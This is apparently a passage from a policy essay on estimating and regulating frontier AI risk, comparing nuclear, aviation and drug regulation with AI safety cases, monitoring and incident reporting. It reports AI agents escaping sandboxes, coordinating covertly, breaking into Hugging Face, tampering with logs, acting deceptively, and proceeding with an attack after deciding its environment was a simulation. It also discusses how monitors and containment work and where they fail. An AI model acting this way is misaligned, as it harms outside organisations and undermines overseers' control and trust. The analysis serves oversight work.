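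Larger human panels have a different limitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe various harms from AI would be over five years. Their estimates don't use test scores, so a developer who has just tested a new model can't use them to find out how much harm the result implies.

### Estimates without an expert panel

Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. They chose the values used in the estimate themselves.

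About 73% of the estimated total comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defenders also benefit from AI. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Without that reduction, but with the worldwide cost of cybercrime at the bottom of its interval, the total would be $13.6 billion. All these figures exceed the paper's reference level of $1 billion, which is taken from California's SB 53. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and the estimate covers a year of mostly small ones.

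The conclusion about public access therefore holds even if two inputs are far off, although it still depends on guesses about how much AI helps attackers. The conclusion about restricted access is less robust. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have, and no published audit shows whether identity checks and monitoring achieve this.

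The paper also proposes a trigger that doesn't rely on the dollar estimate. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model's rate of completed attacks on the UK institute's simulated company network had a lower confidence bound above zero. This was meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the requirement, but a single success puts the bound above zero, however many attempts are made. For one success in ten, the bound is 0.25%. If the bound had to exceed 5%, it would take three successes in ten attempts to trigger the requirement.

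Other researchers have adapted engineering methods without producing a total estimate of harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives assessors a workbook for tracing paths from a model's abilities to harm, and from harm back to abilities. AI assessors can't list a system's parts and look up how often they fail, as reactor analysts can, so they place risks in broad bands and record their reasoning. Two teams can then compare their assumptions, but a band that covers a tenfold range can't show whether a model is just above or just below a limit.

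*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A network can include defences and correlated steps, and analysts can update it after each new test. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of causes, and nobody has the data to estimate them all. According to the paper, researchers will probably start with small networks for a few critical limits.

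*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reviews five safety-critical industries and argues for combining calculated probabilities with fixed requirements. Aircraft regulators do this when they ban single points of failure, however low the calculated risk. Such a requirement still protects people if the calculation is wrong.

### Do explicit numbers help?

Advocates of numerical risk estimates argue that people can use them to see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have estimates of 33% and 60% in mind, as in the Cybench pilot. Society can also compare an estimate with the risk it tolerates. Analysts can use a model to identify which safeguard would help most even when the total risk is uncertain, because they may rank the safeguards in the same order despite disagreeing about the total.

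Jackson and colleagues give the best account of the weaknesses. Their paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include developers of both the SaferAI method and the Bayesian network proposal. Their criticisms are more credible because they have an interest in the field's success. They warn that detailed models can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. They also note that a model covers only the scenarios its makers thought of, so many estimates may be lower bounds, which can justify stricter safeguards but can't show that a system is safe.

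In 2026, AI models under test broke into real organisations' systems without any human attacker asking them to. All nine SaferAI scenarios start with a human attacker, so none of them covers these break-ins, however good the experts' estimates were.

Developers can also manipulate the numbers. In the backward calculation, a developer that assumes five serious attempts a year instead of 50 is allowed to release a model that helps attackers ten times as much. Vague thresholds can be manipulated too, as the arguments over what counts as significant help have shown. With a numerical limit, outsiders can at least see the assumption and recalculate the limit, but only if the developer publishes the inputs. Jackson and colleagues accept that publishing some details would help attackers. They suggest giving those details only to trusted technical bodies, and they oppose letting the same organisation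 advise a developer and later audit it.

Researchers could settle part of this dispute with evidence. If experts accurately predicted the results of several uplift trials in advance, their estimates of untested steps would deserve more trust. The first evidence is discouraging, because forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. Researchers could also give separate teams the same test scores and check whether their harm estimates fall on the same side of a limit. If the teams often disagreed, critics would be right that the estimate depends mainly on who builds the risk model.

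Cybercrime is the best area for checking a complete estimate, because ransomware attacks are frequent and insurers pay for some of the damage. A team could publish a forecast of next year's attacks and losses, then compare it with insurance claims. Even a perfect forecast of the total wouldn't show how much of the harm AI had added, since nobody can observe the same year without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as more attackers use AI, until only trials with recruited participants can provide a baseline.

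## Which regulatory methods carry over to frontier AI?

Without a reliable estimate of harm, AI regulators could still borrow methods from other fields, but each method depends on a condition:

| Method | Where regulators use it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding the conditional probability of harm | Reactor safety | A known path to the accident |
| Assurance by process | Aircraft software, drinking water | Practices known to reduce failures |
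| Validating a proxy against outcomes | Medicine | Many comparable cases |
| Assuming a specified attacker | Nuclear security | An agreed list of the attacker's abilities |
| Counting precursors | Reactor safety | Complete reporting |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. Borrowing a method without meeting the condition it depends on could also undermine it, because a developer would appear to meet a nuclear or medical standard without having the evidence that standard requires.

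### A path nobody had listed

The NRC could bound the chance that core damage kills someone living nearby because engineers knew how radioactive material gets out of a reactor. Threat models describe at least some of the ways that people could cause harm by misusing AI. In 2026, there was no comparable knowledge of how models could cause harm on their own.

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out long tasks inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped from their sandboxes, cooperated although they were supposed to work separately, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An analyst who had assessed each agent on its own would have missed most of the path to the break-in.

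But a bound doesn't strictly require the details. An AI regulator could treat every escape as a catastrophe, as aircraft regulators do with the worst failures, and limit how often escapes happen.

But few developers could meet such a limit. Suppose society tolerates one catastrophe from escaped agents in 1,000 years, and agents escape five times a year:

10⁻³ ÷ 5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

At most one escape in 5,000 may then lead to catastrophe. By the rule of three, confirming this from experience would take 15,000 harmless escapes. Without that evidence, a developer would have to argue from knowledge of what escaped agents do, which is missing.

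### Practices without a track record

Water regulators can require a type of filter because engineers have measured what it removes. Developers know much less about their own practices. After its models had also broken into real systems, Anthropic reported that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses means that its developer didn't intend.)

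A company can also fail to apply a practice it already has. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

The case for process rules is stronger where a company can measure how well a practice works. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI can test this response time as often as it likes. Its monitoring also seems to have improved. In July, monitoring raised an alert eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. When another model reached the internet during training in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes (Business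 Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitors, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. Still, a regulator could reasonably set a maximum time for detecting and stopping an agent, even though nobody yet knows how much a given limit would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

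### Too few comparable models

AI researchers can't yet validate their tests the way cancer researchers validate surrogates, because they have only one large laboratory trial of novices. Companies also lack a common scale for comparing their models. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between AI laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

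Validation is more promising for common misbehaviour. After an internal model took unwanted actions, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models which did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. If several companies published such comparisons for successive models, outsiders could check which tests predict behaviour in real use. The comparisons would provide little evidence about rare disasters, since a test that predicts whether a model deletes the wrong file may not predict whether it attacks a power company.

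### When the attacker is the model

The NRC specifies the attackers that a nuclear plant must defeat. AI developers have no agreed description of the people who might misuse a model, and each company writes its own. If the attacker is the model itself, developers have an advantage over plant owners because they can test their defences against the real attacker. They can also run thousands of these tests, while a nuclear plant might face one mock attack every three years. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems.

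Even thousands of tests may not be enough. If 10,000 escape attempts all failed in testing, the chance of an attempt succeeding could still be 3 in 10,000. If a company's agents then carried out 10 million tasks a year and tried to escape in one of every 100, there could be 30 escapes a year.

The description of the attacker can also be wrong, as it can for a nuclear plant. Before July, sending one agent at a time against the sandbox would have been too weak a test, because the real agents shared what they found. The next model may also be stronger than any used in the tests. OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on the sandbox alone. When it resumed training its most capable models on 1 October after a pause, it cut them off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

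### The incidents of 2026 as precursors

Nuclear analysts learn from incidents that could have become accidents. The AI incidents of 2026 could serve the same purpose, but companies were often slow to notice and report them.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. When the company opened a security incident on 5 July, the people leading the response did not know how significant this activity was. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was, and OpenAI identified its models five days later. That was about eight weeks after the team first saw the unauthorized activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging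 Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it reported three cases of unauthorised access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

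On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misaligned behaviour. It had discovered several of them on 25 May, 114 days earlier, and one on 9 August, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. In one, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but decided not to disclose it because they didn't consider it a security incident. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were not a complete account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

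### From incidents to a rate

Complete reporting would require more than honest companies, because nobody can report an incident that nobody has noticed. An estimate of the rate needs three numbers:

rate = incidents found ÷ (exposure × share of incidents that monitoring catches)

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Suppose a company finds 40 escapes in an exposure of 10 million agent tasks. If monitoring catches 80% of escapes, the true rate is five per million tasks, but if it catches 10%, the rate is 40 per million. The company could estimate the share of escapes it catches by staging some without telling the monitoring team, though it would have to do this for each kind of work. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring especially on internal use and the training of frontier models, but the Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation.

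Control Room could supply the exposure, because it gives every research job its own number. But a simple count of jobs would be misleading. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved. If a company dropped the tasks its models had never solved, its incident rate could fall sharply without its models or sandboxes becoming any safer.

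The company would also have to decide what counts as one incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 took part in the attack. The company could count this as one precursor or as 700, and the choice matters as much as whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three.

The record of each incident should list which barriers failed, held or were switched off. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish the root cause, which models, conditions and safeguards were involved, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. In July the barrier that held was the security of the victim, Hugging Face, which caught the attack before OpenAI knew about it. An analyst should therefore ask what would have happened at a company with weaker security. Anthropic's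 missing filters would count as a precursor even if no contractor ever asked about weapons, much as the NRC counted the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

AI analysts have no equivalent of a plant's risk model for estimating how close an incident came to catastrophe. The evidence can also be worse, because AI agents, unlike faulty plant equipment, may alter the records of what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a post with the same title that agents tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

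Developers can use a list of failed barriers to decide what to repair, even without a reliable incident rate. Anthropic's search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure shows that one company's report can lead another to find its own incidents. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, makes the main argument against relying on precursors. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More capable agents might hide better, so the number of detected incidents could fall because models are safer or because their actions are harder to detect.

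### What the law requires

The reporting duties in the EU and in US states are mainly for serious harm:

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU *Code of Practice* | Serious incidents, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, certain events that kill or injure people, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
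| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |

None of these rules requires developers to report how many agents they ran, so officials couldn't calculate an incident rate from the reports. The Hugging Face breach fits the EU's category of cybersecurity breaches fairly well. California wouldn't require a death for the breach to count, but a regulator would have to show that the agents' deception of OpenAI materially increased catastrophic risk.

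Internal models are another likely gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both the EU and California. The framework covers released models, but internal models only in some cases. An internal research model was the main cause of the July breach.

The deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a shorter one wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's April incident. Anthropic noticed nothing for three months, but it published its findings a week after starting its review and would have met a 15-day deadline. A duty to search old records, or to test monitoring with staged incidents, would directly address slow detection.

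OpenAI has called for common severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. These would make companies' reports easier to compare. The reports should include near misses, or officials will mostly learn about failures after they have hurt someone.

### Provisional release

A developer could also borrow from accelerated drug approval by releasing a model to a limited group and confirming its safety later. OpenAI did something similar with a model for long tasks. When its staff began using the model, they saw failures that the tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then let some staff use it again.

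Limited release exposes fewer people to failures that only real use can reveal, and a company can immediately shut off a model that runs on its own servers. But OpenAI itself chose the evidence, the deadline and the conditions for restoring access, whereas the FDA can require a confirmatory trial and withdraw a drug.

Confirming a drug's benefit usually takes years, and an AI model would be obsolete by then. A duty to confirm safety would therefore have to apply to something that outlasts a single model, such as a type of safeguard used across several models. To enforce this duty, a regulator could let permission for wider release expire unless the developer submits the evidence by a fixed date.

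New drugs and frontier AI also differ in who bears the risk. A patient with advanced cancer accepts the danger of a new drug in the hope of living longer, whereas Hugging Face got nothing in return for the risk that OpenAI's agents created. Provisional release wouldn't have prevented that breach, because the model behind it had never been released.

### Safety cases

A developer can present a safety case instead of meeting a fixed list of requirements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers make such arguments for developing a model as well as deploying it. Ideally, the argument would put an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, but Anthropic has described its own early examples as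 sketches. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes a fuller attempt, in which his team listed nine paths to harm, defended a few dozen small claims, and then argued that the risk from each path was low.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The documents would cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情, describes a review in which a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and each of several senior leaders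 can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and training pauses if a new problem could invalidate the argument.

According to Raj, by November OpenAI required every research job that used agents to be linked to an approved safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September proposal covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves to internal use or release.

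The July breach shows what a safety case could add. A safety case for that evaluation would have included the claims that agents couldn't reach the internet or communicate with each other. A team saw evidence against both claims in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. If the claims had been written down, with a rule to pause testing when one failed, that evidence should have stopped the tests. This would have worked only if the team had known about the claims.

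However, people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible precaution against this, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. In thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal would be enough, though he thinks fully implementing it would be a huge improvement.

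OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that every company should prove it has adequate safeguards before a model passes a capability threshold. They did not say who would enforce this. Without an outside body that can reject its safety case, a developer could keep revising the case until its own leaders accepted it.

### What engineers can't copy from reactors

A reactor changes little from year to year, so old evidence about it stays useful. Good results for one AI model, however, don't show that its successor is safe, even when the two are closely related. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled it because the newer model was more deceptive and more likely to act without permission.

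An AI model's abilities are also more general than those of a pump or a drug. In July, the agents got out of the test by using the skill OpenAI wanted to measure, finding software flaws. Engineers can build a steel containment that is independent of the reactor's fuel, but developers have to contain a model with software. A model that is good at finding software flaws may also find them in its containment.

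Regulators can ground an aircraft or take a drug off the market. Control Room can stop a model on OpenAI's servers, but no one can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Provisional release makes little sense for such a model, and its developer can't count on adding safeguards if a later precursor reveals a danger. A safety case for publishing the weights has to hold for every later use and modification.

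A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise when a laboratory counts oocysts. OpenAI proposes to measure how often models recognise tests and to block further progress above a set level. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, according to the letter from Casar's office, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead.
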